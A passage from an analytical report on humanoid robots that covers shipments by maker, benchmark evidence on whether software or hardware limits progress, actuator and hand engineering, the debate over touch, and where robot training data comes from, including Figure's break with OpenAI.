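| UBTech | Walker S series and others | 1,079 full-size in 2025; about 1,000 in the first half of 2026 | Car and electronics factories, training data | Unitree's prospectus, May 2026; Counterpoint Research, August 2026 |
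| Figure | Figure 02, Figure 03 | About 150 in 2025 (estimate) | Loading parts at BMW; development | Omdia, January 2026; Figure, November 2025 |
| Agility | Digit | About 150 in 2025 (estimate) | Moving totes in warehouses | Omdia, January 2026; O'Brien, December 2025 |
| Apptronik | Apollo | Trial robots, no total given | Factory and warehouse trials | Company announcements, 2024–2025 |
| Boston Dynamics | Atlas | All 2026 robots assigned, no total given | Training and testing at Hyundai and Google DeepMind | Boston Dynamics, January 2026 |
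| 1X | NEO | First home deliveries planned for 2026 | Housework, partly by remote control | 1X, October 2025 |
| Tesla | Optimus V3 | None to outside customers | Internal testing and data collection | Lambert, October 2026 |
| XPENG | IRON | None sold | Planned work in its own stores | Adorno, November 2026 |

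## Is software or hardware the main obstacle?

Most of the humanoids shipped so far have gone to laboratories, training centers and stages, and the companies disagree about what keeps them out of ordinary jobs. Altman thinks the missing part is the brain. Physical Intelligence, a US company that makes AI models for other companies' robots, has built its business on a similar view. Its paper *π0.5* (2025) calls generalization, the ability to do even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects, the biggest challenge in robotics. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service, opened in October 2026, that lets robot makers upload recordings, adapt its latest model and run it on their own machines. Customers will pay for the service only if a better model can make their existing robots more capable.

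The opposing view is that hands, gears and durability limit robots however good their AI is. "The AI is not the bottleneck. The joint is," according to humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026). That line promotes a 249-page report on joints, so the publisher has a commercial interest in the claim, but Tesla's trouble with Optimus's hands also supports it.

People disagree partly because they have different goals in mind. The main obstacle to folding one towel in an unfamiliar house may differ from the main obstacle to folding towels every day for a year, or to building a million robots that can do it.

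### Tests in unfamiliar places

The best evidence for the software side comes from Figure. In September 2026, it took its Figure 03 humanoid to 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. Figure had collected no data in these homes, and the toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, Figure gave no partial credit, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety.

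Figure's new model, Helix 2.5, passed 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A comparison network passed 9 percent. The two networks shared the same architecture, hardware and recordings of the three tasks, but Figure had first trained Helix 2.5 on a huge collection of human behavior. Better training alone made the same hardware about six times as successful, which suggests that hardware was not the main obstacle.

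Figure ran this test itself, and the robot had learned the three tasks elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reported that others in the industry say the model doesn't really generalize at all. The results do support generalization to new homes, but the test didn't include new tasks. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), posted four hours of footage, which probably doesn't cover all 420 trials, since that would leave only 34 seconds for each.

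Physical Intelligence went further and tested its model on a different robot. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA for robots with one or two arms. In four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, the model followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than the company's earlier models. It then folded a shirt with a pair of longer, heavier arms for which it had no laundry recordings. It matched expert teleoperators, who were trying the task on those arms for the first time and would presumably have improved with practice.

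Independent tests show weaker performance. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. Local evaluators invented tasks using whatever objects were there and ran two models on each task without knowing which was which. No model succeeded more than 13 percent of the time in any of the six task categories, which included picking and placing, opening and closing, and using tools.

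Familiar tasks went much better, at least for robot arms. The team recorded 100 demonstrations of each task on the test robot at the test site, trained five VLAs on them, and gave each VLA 25 attempts per task. The results below are for Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which did best on two of the four robots.

| Robot | Two of its five tasks | Full success | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a low-cost arm | Stack bowls, stand a bottle upright | 77.6% | 85.4% |
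| Franka, a research arm | Close a laptop, put a mug on a coaster | 84.0% | 91.2% |
| YAM, a pair of arms | Stack cups, sweep with a dustpan | 93.6% | 97.2% |
| Unitree G1, a humanoid | Carry a box, load a washing machine | 0% | 16.3% |

The other four VLAs didn't complete a single task on the G1 either, so the total was zero successes in 625 attempts. The G1's body could evidently do the tasks, because a person with a headset had steered the same kind of robot through each one 100 times to record the demonstrations. The VLAs couldn't learn the tasks from those examples. Having to balance while reaching surely made the tasks harder, but it's unclear from the table how much the legs contributed to the failures, because each robot had different tasks.

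*LocoManiLab* (2026), a testbed for humanoids that walk and handle objects, found a similar gap between familiar and new tasks. The model that did best on new tasks succeeded 25.2 percent of the time, compared with 80.2 percent on tasks from its training. No model averaged more than 15.5 percent success in new surroundings. Weak motors or loose gears would hurt familiar tasks too, so most of this gap must come from the software.

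### Why long tasks fail more often

Small errors add up over the steps of a task, just as they do over a world model's predictions. If each of 20 steps is 98 percent reliable and the errors are independent, the whole task succeeds about 67 percent of the time:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

To raise that to 95 percent, the robot would have to fail at only about one step in 390 instead of one in 50. If it still failed at one in 50 but learned to notice and fix four out of five of those mistakes, the whole task would succeed about 92 percent of the time.

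The same arithmetic applies to Figure's result. Suppose the robot had to put away 14 toys and passed the tidying task as often as it passed the three tasks overall. Helix 2.5 would then have handled about 96 percent of the toys correctly, and the comparison network about 84 percent. A robot that makes a mistake with one toy in 25 is already useful if someone is home to pick up that toy, but it would fail Figure's test almost half the time.

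Nguyen and colleagues tested models on tasks outside their training. The success rate fell from 30.7 percent on tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty to 0.4 percent on tasks rated 9 or 10. Average progress on the hardest tasks was only 3.5 percent. The models mostly failed near the start, so the accumulation of small errors can't fully explain the failures.

On easier or more familiar tasks, failures often came at the end. When the Franka arm had to close a laptop, π0.5 got the lid nearly shut in all 25 attempts but fully closed it in only 17. Another VLA, MolmoAct2, nearly closed it 24 times and finished 7. *X2Real* (2026) found the same pattern in simulation, where models often completed the early steps of plugging in a charger or driving a screw but almost never finished. These final movements depend on contact and small forces, which cameras show poorly. Either more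 training or a better sense of touch might fix these failures.

### How quickly the models are improving

Success rates from 2025 are already a poor guide to what models can do. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines robot benchmarks into one index and compares each model with π0, Physical Intelligence's 2024 model. The leading model's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months for two years, and about every five weeks since September 2026. Models made no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August, but the leading model's odds of outscoring π0 on them rose 21-fold in the next three months.

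The two leaders on November 23 were OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, general-purpose models that control a robot by writing code. This supports Altman's third step, that OpenAI is unusually good at building the models robots need. Nguyen and colleagues saw signs that slightly older general-purpose models could outperform VLAs. In 901 direct comparisons, the general-purpose models got further 394 times, got less far 265 times, and tied 242 times.

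A robot can outperform an old model and still be unreliable. The best general-purpose model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC, a real-robot benchmark, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing. *WorldLeague* (2026) tested 13 systems on 60 simulated tasks, and the best, Claude Fable 5.2, fully succeeded at 13. Playground calculates that the top system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks within a year if the pace since September continues, but only about a quarter at the slower two-year pace. The higher projection is based on only three months of progress.

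### Why hands are hard to build

The robots tested by Nguyen and colleagues and by Ai and colleagues, including the humanoid, all had simple two-fingered grippers. The models' success therefore doesn't show that a robot with human-like fingers would work as well, or how long the fingers would last.

Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its hands, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. Almost two-thirds of its actuators therefore have to fit in its hands and forearms. Small motors are weak because torque is roughly proportional to a motor's volume. An otherwise similar motor half as long and half as wide produces about one-eighth of the torque.

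A fingertip 8 centimeters from the knuckle needs 1.6 newton-meters of torque at the knuckle to press with 20 newtons. If a motor that fits in the palm delivers 0.01 newton-meters, the gears have to multiply its torque by 160, even without friction. Those gears have tiny teeth that carry large forces, and a hard knock on the finger can break them.

High gearing also makes a finger less sensitive. A push on the fingertip has to turn the motor backwards through the gears, which multiply the effect of the motor's inertia by 160², or 25,600. Software can estimate contact forces from the motor's current, but in a highly geared finger, friction and inertia hide most light touches. Stronger motors would need less gearing, but they would be larger and heavier.

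The weight of the hand's motors matters because the hand is at the end of the arm. Half a kilogram of motors in a hand 60 centimeters from the shoulder adds about 2.9 newton-meters to the torque the shoulder must supply when the arm is outstretched. Putting the same motors in the forearm, 35 centimeters from the shoulder, adds only about 1.7 newton-meters, but it crowds the forearm, which was the part that failed most often on Figure's robot at BMW.

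Touch sensors need some of the same space, and their wires have to bend with the fingers. A sensor must be near the surface to detect an edge or the beginning of a slip, but the surface wears first. Thicker skin protects the sensor but blurs what it detects. A maker could sell replaceable fingertips, though each new one might need calibration. McKinsey says that many of the leading touch sensors come from start-ups and research companies and that no design has become standard.

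Industry has mostly avoided these problems by not using jointed fingers, according to Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the factory robot Baxter. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, he writes that nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong, robust and long-lasting enough for real industrial work. Factories use suction cups and two-fingered grippers instead, and one German company sells more than 1,000 varieties of these grippers.

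### What actuators cost, and where their parts come from

The rest of the body has more room, but weight is still a problem. Engineers compare actuators by torque density, the torque they deliver per kilogram. A 2-kilogram actuator that produces 60 newton-meters has a torque density of 30 newton-meters per kilogram. Low torque density is a problem because extra weight at one joint increases the load on others. An extra kilogram at the elbow, 30 centimeters from the shoulder, adds almost 3 newton-meters to the load on the shoulder. The shoulder then needs a stronger and heavier actuator, and the legs have to carry all the added weight.

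Roller screws help where a joint needs a strong push, as in a leg. In a planetary roller screw, threaded rollers sit between a central screw and a nut, and turning the screw moves the nut along it:

force = 2π × torque × efficiency ÷ distance the nut moves per turn

If a roller screw moves its nut 5 millimeters per turn at 80 percent efficiency, a torque of 1 newton-meter makes the nut push with about 1,000 newtons, the weight of a 100-kilogram object. Applied 5 centimeters from the center of the knee, that force produces about 50 newton-meters of torque. The rollers spread the load over many contacts, so the screw can withstand the shock of a footstep, but only if the maker cuts the threads evenly enough for the rollers to share the load. McKinsey names SKF and a few Asian companies as suppliers and expects demand from humanoid makers to outgrow the suppliers' capacity.

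Motors also need strong magnets, usually made of neodymium, iron and boron. A cheap ferrite magnet is roughly a third as strong, so a similar motor using ferrite would need about three times the current for the same torque and would produce nine times the heat in its windings. China does about 69 percent of the world's rare-earth mining and 90 percent of magnet processing, according to McKinsey, and its export licensing has already disrupted the market. Musk has said magnet supply affected Optimus production.

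McKinsey's article estimates that a humanoid's parts cost $30,000 to $150,000, with actuators making up 40 to 60 percent of that. The actuators in the cheapest robot would therefore cost $12,000 to $18,000. But some humanoids fall below this range, such as Unitree's, which cost only about $10,000 each to make in 2025, judging by the company's average price and gross margin. Many of Unitree's humanoids are small, and McKinsey's estimate is probably for larger, stronger machines.

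Actuators' large share of the cost is mainly an obstacle to selling cheap robots in large numbers. It isn't necessarily a large technical obstacle, because an expensive actuator may work well. McKinsey cites a widely held long-term target of less than $20,000 for a robot's parts. If actuators still made up half of that, each of the 78 in a robot like Optimus could cost no more than $128 on average.

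Brooks doubts that robot prices can fall as computer chip prices did, because a robot that lifts real objects can't keep shrinking. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that today's machines may be four times as large as they need to be, which might allow a fourfold drop in price. Even that limited drop would bring McKinsey's cheapest robot to $7,500, well below the target, and its most expensive to $37,500.

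Shortages of gears, screws and magnets threaten Tesla's plan for a million robots a year far more than OpenAI's demo in 2027.

### The argument over touch

Brooks's main argument in the essay is about touch, and it challenges software and hardware at the same time. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI learned speech, images and text from data that people already knew how to record, store and transmit.
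2. Nobody has comparable technology for touch.
3. Human dexterity depends on touch.
4. Training a robot on videos of people therefore leaves out information that it needs.

For the third step, Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. When her fingertips were numbed, she took about four times as long. Brooks also cites an estimate that the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. XPENG's IRON has more than 1,500 touch points on its entire body.

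The Robot Report argues that human muscles are imprecise actuators, and that people do precise work by using their senses to correct each movement as they make it. If robots could do the same, they might manage with less precise, cheaper gears.

The woman in the match experiment did eventually light the match, so the experiment doesn't quite show that touch is indispensable. She could also still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles, so we can't infer how she would manage with vision alone. Brooks's history of AI is also less uniform than his argument requires. Speech recognition relied on elaborate processing of the sound, but images reach a neural network almost as the camera recorded them. Brooks, however, counts the network's structure as part of the processing.

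Physical Intelligence's results are the best reply so far. Ai and colleagues' model receives only camera images and the robot's joint positions, yet it peels vegetables, makes espresso and replaces a trash bag. Joint positions contain some information about force. Many joint controllers act like springs, so a joint lags further behind its target the harder something pushes against it. A network could learn to use that lag as a crude sense of touch, though a stiff, highly geared finger would provide less information than a simple gripper on a good arm.

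Figure has also partly accepted Brooks's point. The essay criticized Figure for planning to learn dexterity from video. Figure's *Project Go-Big* announced a robot trained only on human video, but that robot learned to navigate cluttered rooms, which requires no touch. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later Figure network that also receives signals from touch sensors in the fingertips and cameras in the palms. The robot can now use touch when it acts, although ordinary video of people still doesn't record touch.

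Brooks's argument fits the tasks that models do worst. In *RoboChallenge* (2025), π0.5 succeeded 90 percent of the time at putting shoes on a rack but only 20 percent at plugging in a network cable. Playground's precision has risen sharply since August, which counts against the argument because better software produced gains on tasks where touch ought to help. Brooks also predicted that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away, a forecast that looks less likely to be right now than it did in 2025. He has a commercial interest in that forecast, because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots.

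### What would settle the question

Software limits can explain why Figure's robot did so much better with a better-trained network, and why models that succeed on familiar tasks fail on new ones, but they do little to explain broken forearms and worn fingertips. Hardware limits explain that damage and the scarcity of jointed fingers in factories, but are harder to reconcile with the G1, which did its tasks when a person controlled it.

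Software and hardware problems also affect each other. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that a robot's ability depends on how its models, body and controls work together. For example, fingertips last longer if the model keeps the robot from gripping harder than necessary, and a touch sensor helps only if the model has learned to use it.

A direct way to separate software limits from hardware limits would be to test the same robot on the same unfamiliar tasks, once controlled by a practiced teleoperator and once by the best available model, and to continue the tests for months.

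| Practiced operator | Best model | Likely main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds at a useful speed | Fails or is much slower | Software |
| Fails or is very slow | Fails or is very slow | The body, or what the operator can see and feel |
| Succeeds until parts wear out | Succeeds until parts wear out | Durability |

The evidence so far is mixed. The G1 fits the first row on success, but its operators' speed is unknown. 1X's NEO seemed closer to the second row, because it was slow to load a dishwasher even with a person controlling it. A poor view or delayed controls could have caused that slowness, so the test should give the operator the best interface available, including touch feedback.

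A maker could test Brooks's claim by training two copies of the same network on tasks such as plugging in a charger, one with fingertip sensor data and one without. If both did equally well, vision and joint positions would be enough for much more than Brooks expects. If only the copy with touch data succeeded, Tesla and Figure would need to record touch as well as video.

Until someone publishes such tests, software looks like the bigger obstacle to doing a new task in an unfamiliar place. Durability is more likely to limit a robot that works every day, but none of these experiments measured it. Figure ran only 420 trials in homes, whereas its older robot loaded 90,000 parts at BMW.

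## Where the training data comes from, and whether a company must own the robots

Figure's robot succeeded about six times as often in strangers' homes after Figure trained its network on a huge collection of human behavior. If software is the main obstacle to robots doing new tasks in new places, progress depends heavily on who can get such recordings. The largest collections reported in 2026 show people at work rather than robots, although many people in the industry treat the need for recordings as a reason for a company to build its own robots.

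### Why robots have no equivalent of internet text

A language model learns by predicting the next word, so every sentence on the internet, though written for other reasons, supplies both the input and the correct answer. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and that the research group Epoch AI estimated the total stock of good, accessible text at around 300 trillion.

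A network that controls a robot has to predict movements, which hardly anyone records. A video of someone opening a jar shows the hands and the lid, but not how hard the fingers pressed, and it contains no motor commands to copy. The largest open dataset of robots doing tasks, ABC-130K, has only 3,500 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. One person working full-time would reach that total in less than two years. By comparison, reading aloud Epoch AI's 300 trillion tokens of text would take 25 billion hours at 200 tokens a minute.

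### Teleoperation: accurate but slow

Teleoperation produces the data closest to what a robot's network needs, because it records images and movements on the same body that will later do the task. Potter considers this match its main benefit.

Teleoperation is also tedious. Christopher (2026) reported in *How to train your robot, over and over* that an operator at Encord, a San Francisco start-up that sells such recordings, can spend eight hours a day making a pair of robot arms pour the same cup of coffee. Encord charges up to $1,000 for an hour of data. The hardware costs $40,000 or more per station, according to a pitch on Y Combinator's website for the start-up Sensei, though Sensei was selling an alternative. Spread over three years of single shifts, $40,000 comes to about $7 an hour, a very small part of Encord's top price. Most of the rest presumably covers people, processing, profit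 and unusable recordings. Potter understands that only a fraction of teleoperated data ends up being useful.

The main thing missing from this data is touch. The Robot Report points out that operators usually can't feel the object or judge its distance well, so they move slowly and overcorrect, and the network learns to do the same. Failures are missing too. Encord's coffee pourer deletes the attempts that end in a spill, which keeps the examples clean but leaves the network with few examples of how spills begin.

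Teleoperation works well for tasks that the maker can specify in advance, at least for robot arms, as π0.5's results on familiar tasks showed. Covering everything people do at home this way would take far more operators. China has more than 40 state-owned centers for collecting robot data, according to Christopher, and Tutor Intelligence runs 100 robots in Massachusetts with operators in Boston, Mexico and the Philippines.

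### Grippers that people carry around

A company can collect similar data without a robot by giving a person the robot's gripper. The person does the task with it and feels the object's resistance through the handle, while sensors record where the gripper goes and when it closes. Xiaomi (2026) trained a model on 100,000 hours of such recordings from more than 1,700 kinds of settings, then added data from real robots, including more than 7,200 hours it had collected in homes.

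In November 2025, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from Generalist, a US start-up that trains robot models, reported 270,000 hours of recordings, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026 the company had over half a million hours. It trained the base of its next model, GEN-1, on data from low-cost devices that people wear while they work, without any robot data, and then added about one hour of robot data for each task. On the tasks Generalist reported, GEN-1 succeeded 99 percent of the time on average, compared with 19 percent for networks without the earlier training.

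Generalist also found that the error of its networks on a new task followed a power law:

error = (*c* ÷ *D*)^α

Here *D* is the number of recorded movements in the earlier training, and *c* and α are constants that depend on the task. Each doubling of *D* multiplies the error by the same factor, so the gains shrink but never stop. If α were 0.1, for example, a doubling would cut the error by about 7 percent. As long as the trend holds, a company can estimate how much data it needs before paying for it.

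These devices don't capture the robot's own joints, delays and motor limits, so both companies add some robot data at the end. A handheld gripper also can't record what five fingers do.

### Video of people at work

Collecting video from cameras worn on people's heads is easier still. In May 2026, according to Understanding AI, a start-up called Shift offered to clean any New York apartment for free because it planned to sell robot companies the recordings from cameras on its cleaners' caps. Memories.ai says that gig workers film their jobs for it and that its customers include three leading AI labs (Shao 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*).

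Filming costs much less than preparing the footage for training. An industry expert told the newsletter ChinaTalk that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to record and another 500 to 700 yuan to prepare, according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026). The total is roughly $90 to $120 an hour, around a tenth of Encord's top price for teleoperation.

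Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, tested what more hours of video are worth. The team, mostly at Nvidia, worked in four steps:

1. Software estimated the positions of 21 points on each hand throughout the video, as well as the movement of the camera.
2. It converted these into wrist movements and into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom.
3. A VLA learned to predict the movements from the images and a written instruction.
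4. The team trained the VLA further on teleoperated demonstrations of five difficult tasks, such as separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. Four tasks had 100 demonstrations each, and rolling up a shirt had 20.

The researchers did this with 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of video and kept the last step the same. The average score on the real robot, which includes credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 with the least video to 0.71 with the most, or a little under 0.1 for each doubling. At $100 an hour, the next doubling would cost about $2 million and the one after that $4 million, which a well-funded company can easily afford.

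The error in predicting hand movements on new videos fell along a nearly perfect line:

error = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(*D*)

Zheng and colleagues define *D* as the number of hours, but the error would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. The formula makes sense if *D* is in thousands of hours, which gives an error of 0.024 with 1,000 hours and 0.015 with 20,000. Unlike Generalist's power law, this line still reaches zero, at very roughly 3 million hours, so the improvement must slow down before then. Zheng and colleagues saw no sign of a slowdown up to 20,000 hours and didn't extrapolate further.

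Large collections of human video already exist. *HumanNet* (Deng and Zhou, 2026) describes a million hours, some filmed from the worker's viewpoint and some from outside. Nvidia also has a million hours and released 100,000 of them in November, with the tracked positions of people's heads and hands (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*). Lightwheel had released 100,000 hours of first-person video in September, covering cleaning, assembly, construction and shop work. Paxton (2026) argues in *Ep#102* that such video is cheap and varied, and that it shows real physics, which a simulation can only approximate.

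Finger tracking matters a great deal. When Zheng and colleagues trained a network on wrist movements alone, it did poorly on every task and often gripped tools too weakly or closed the hand too soon. A million hours of video with blurred or hidden fingers may be less useful than a much smaller collection with good tracking. Even good tracking does not record the forces and the sense of touch that Brooks considers essential.

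Human video doesn't remove the need for a robot either. For their best results, Zheng and colleagues added about 50 hours of recordings of people and only 4 hours of recordings of robots doing similar tasks, with matching tables and cameras. The robot could then fold a shirt with 88 percent success after one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. It failed when either the matched recordings or the 20,000 hours of video were left out.

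### Simulation: good for legs, less so for hands

A simulator records everything, including the exact force at every contact, and costs almost nothing per hour. OpenAI's Dactyl accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience, or 114 million hours. If the computers had cost $5 million, an invented figure, each hour would have cost about 4 cents, not counting the salaries of the engineers who built the simulation.

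Simulation has largely solved the data problem for walking. Almost every humanoid maker teaches its robots to walk by reinforcement learning in simulation, according to Understanding AI. Skild AI, a US company that makes models for many kinds of robots, trained a model for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and it could control a four-legged robot even after engineers had sawed the robot's legs in half.

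Handling objects is harder to learn by trial and error. A simulated robot that moves at random may swing its arm millions of times without hitting a nail with a hammer, so it never gets a reward. In a 2017 experiment that Understanding AI describes, a simulated robot needed 50 hours of training to learn hammering, even with small rewards for getting closer, and still held the hammer awkwardly. With 25 human demonstrations to start from, it learned in about six hours and hammered better. Even a company that relies on simulation can save a lot of training time with a few recordings of people.

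A simulation also misses whatever its programmers can't describe accurately, such as friction, cloth and food. The Allen Institute for AI tried to make up for this with variety, generating 5,704 hours of robot movements in 94,200 simulated settings. A model trained on this data could do several simple tasks on a real robot, such as putting an apple on a plate. The researchers didn't try fitting a peg into a hole or folding cloth, and named both as open problems. World models learned from video may eventually simulate such things better.

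Simulated recordings can also serve as demonstrations. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that can imitate a single demonstration lasting a few seconds, without further training. It succeeded in 59 percent of attempts across ten short tasks. For some tasks the demonstration could come from a simulator, although the model had never trained on simulated data.

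### Robots that practice by themselves

A robot that practices on its own records how its joints move, its delays and mistakes, and what happened after each mistake. Neither a video of a person nor a cleaned-up teleoperation recording contains all of that. Practice can also make the robot better than its teachers. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, faster than in the demonstrations it learned from, which Generalist attributes partly to learning from experience.

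Skild's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, told Understanding AI that robots need data to become useful, but they have to do some useful work before their work can produce good data. Tesla plans to get around this with its Optimus Academy, by paying for the robots' practice itself before any customer does.

Suppose Tesla puts 10,000 robots in the Academy, the lower end of its plan, and each practices 16 hours a day on 300 days a year:

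10,000 × 16 × 300 = 48 million robot-hours a year

| Collection | Hours | What it records | How many times larger 48 million hours is |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-130K | 3,500 | Robots doing tasks | About 13,700 |
| Zheng and colleagues' training videos | 20,854 | People, mostly with head-mounted cameras | About 2,300 |
| Xiaomi's first training stage | 100,000 | People with handheld grippers | 480 |
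| Generalist, April 2026 | More than 500,000 | People with wearable devices | Up to 96 |
| HumanNet, and Nvidia's internal collection | 1 million each | People on video | 48 |

The Academy would match a million-hour collection in its first week. The hours would also be cheap. A robot that cost $50,000 and lasted only a year would cost about $10 per hour of practice, and one technician for every ten robots, paid $40 an hour, would add $4.

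The robots may not last even that long, since Tesla is still trying to make the hands durable. But if half of them were always out for repairs, 24 million hours would still remain.

The bigger problem is that the hours are likely to be repetitive. If the Academy had 200 tasks and 50 practice rooms, and every task took place in every room, each of the 10,000 combinations would get 4,800 hours of practice a year. After the first few hundred hours of picking the same screws out of the same box, more practice would teach a robot little about boxes in general. Zheng and colleagues' videos, by comparison, cover 6,015 tasks and 9,869 scenes, with about two hours of video per scene.

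The research mostly supports using varied training data. Zheng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which robots trained in more environments and with more objects handled new situations better, while more demonstrations of the same thing soon stopped helping. Generalist also concludes that quality and diversity matter more than volume, but its published comparison is weaker evidence than that conclusion implies, because prediction errors differed by less than 5 percent across eight training collections.

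Repetition is useful for capturing rare failures. If a screw jams once in 10,000 attempts, a set of 1,000 demonstrations will probably not include a single jam. With one attempt every 10 seconds, the Academy's robots would make 57.6 million attempts a day and encounter the jam about 5,760 times. Such data could raise a robot from 98 percent reliability to the 99.9 percent that a factory might want. The Academy therefore fits Tesla's plan to sell robots for repetitive industrial work first, but it would do much less for a robot that has to tidy a stranger's living room, unless Tesla keeps changing the rooms, objects and tasks.

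### Why Figure left OpenAI

OpenAI entered the humanoid business as an investor. Its Startup Fund led a $23.5 million funding round for 1X in March 2023 and joined a $100 million round in January 2024, according to Sacra's *1X Technologies*. A month later it joined Figure's $675 million round, and OpenAI agreed to build AI models for Figure's humanoids. Figure expected the models to help its robots "process and reason from language", according to *OpenAI wants to implant its ChatGPT-style tech into humanoid robots* (O'Brien, 2024).

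Figure ended the collaboration in February 2025. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, gave three reasons, according to The Decoder's *Robotics startup Figure AI drops OpenAI partnership* (2025):

- Language models were becoming interchangeable and had turned into "the smallest piece of the puzzle".
- The harder part was designing new models that control a robot at high speed.
- Working with an outside AI company was cumbersome, and Figure no longer needed one because it built all its models itself.

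Adcock also said that AI for robots requires a company to integrate the hardware with the software, according to humanoid.guide. This makes engineering sense. If Figure redesigns a wrist, the new joint may respond a few milliseconds later than the old one. The people who train the network need to know immediately, but an outside supplier may not find out until the robot starts dropping objects.

But Adcock's stated reasons are mainly about control and convenience, and the first is a complaint about what OpenAI had to offer. OpenAI supplied language and reasoning, which Figure could increasingly get elsewhere. That objection doesn't apply to a supplier that specializes in movement. Generalist, for example, doesn't need to build the robot's body for its GEN-1.5 model to produce movements at 100 steps per second.

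Figure may also have wanted to avoid sharing its designs and recordings with a possible competitor, although Adcock's published explanation doesn't mention this. It had good cause to be careful, because on December 24, 2024, six weeks before Figure's announcement, The Information reported that OpenAI staff had been discussing a humanoid of their own, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI has considered developing a humanoid robot* (2024).

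For OpenAI, the break showed the risk of relying on someone else's robots. An investor doesn't automatically get the recordings from a company's robots, and a partner can leave. The case for ownership, according to humanoid.guide, is that OpenAI would know what each robot attempted, how hard it gripped and what moved as a result. OpenAI could also collect data for a particular weakness, retrain the model and test it on the same hardware, as Mossalgue describes. These reasons make it understandable that OpenAI went from investing in robot makers to competing with them, but they don't show that it needed to do so to get good data.

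### Companies that supply models for other makers' robots

Several companies are betting that they don't need to own the robots. They train models for robots that other companies build, and investors value some of them highly. *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation* (Dotson, 2026) reported Generalist's new funding in June. Physical Intelligence has raised more than $1 billion and was seeking another billion in the spring at a valuation of $11 billion, according to NeuronFeed's summary of a report by The Information. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, held talks about buying Physical Intelligence at around the same time, so at least one leading AI lab seriously considered entering robotics without first building a robot.

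These suppliers also have results on robots they don't make, such as Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding test. Zheng and colleagues tested Nvidia's approach on a wheeled humanoid from the Chinese company Galaxea, with hands from another maker, Sharpa. They then tested it on Unitree's G1, which has shorter arms and, in this test, three-fingered hands. Training on human video improved the G1's success rate on two tasks by more than 30 percentage points, after the team added some recordings from the G1 itself. A separate network, which didn't use the human video, kept the G1 upright.

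Google DeepMind works with several robot makers. In June 2025 it announced Gemini Robotics On-Device, a model trained on one kind of two-armed research robot. It adapted the model to a different pair of arms and to Apptronik's Apollo humanoid. DeepMind is now also the research partner for Boston Dynamics' Atlas.

Skild takes the idea furthest. Pathak argues that a model trained on enough different simulated bodies and settings will adapt to a real body it has never controlled. Skild's S1 model, released in August 2026, was impressively good at learning new tasks from people, according to Understanding AI. But most of the experts the newsletter interviewed were less optimistic about simulation than Pathak was.

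Nvidia sells chips and software to robot makers, so it benefits from having many competent robots, whoever builds them. Giving away 100,000 hours of recordings therefore makes commercial sense, though O'Shei notes that Nvidia kept the other 900,000.

These examples show that skills can carry over from one robot body to another. If they couldn't, each maker would have to start almost from nothing, and the argument for vertical integration would be much stronger. But most of the results come from arms or from robots with simple grippers, and none of the examples shows a supplier's model running a large fleet of humanoids at customers' sites.

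### What a company gains by owning the robots

These experiments used little robot data. Zheng and colleagues used 4 hours of matched robot recordings, plus the demonstrations for each task. Xiaomi's 7,200 hours from homes are among the largest amounts, but a company could buy four robots and record that much in a year by running them one shift a day. A million hours of prepared human video would cost about $90 million to $120 million at ChinaTalk's prices, while 10,000 robots at $50,000 each would cost $500 million, excluding repairs.

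Even Figure's results support this. The gain in unfamiliar homes came from training on data about human behavior, which Figure could have collected without making any robots.

Buying data and robots has limits. EconoTimes reports that data made to one customer's requirements is expensive to produce and hard to resell, so vendors may not want to make recordings for an unusual hand. A company that buys its robots also can't easily add a touch sensor to a fingertip or read the temperature of a motor that the manufacturer has locked. If touch matters as much as Brooks thinks, a company that designs both the fingers and the model will have an advantage that competitors can't make up for with video.

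The other advantage comes later, when robots are good enough to earn money. Each robot then produces recordings while a customer pays for its work, and better recordings lead to better robots. Understanding AI describes this as a flywheel that could keep the leading companies ahead. Those recordings would also be more varied than an academy's, since every customer's building is different.

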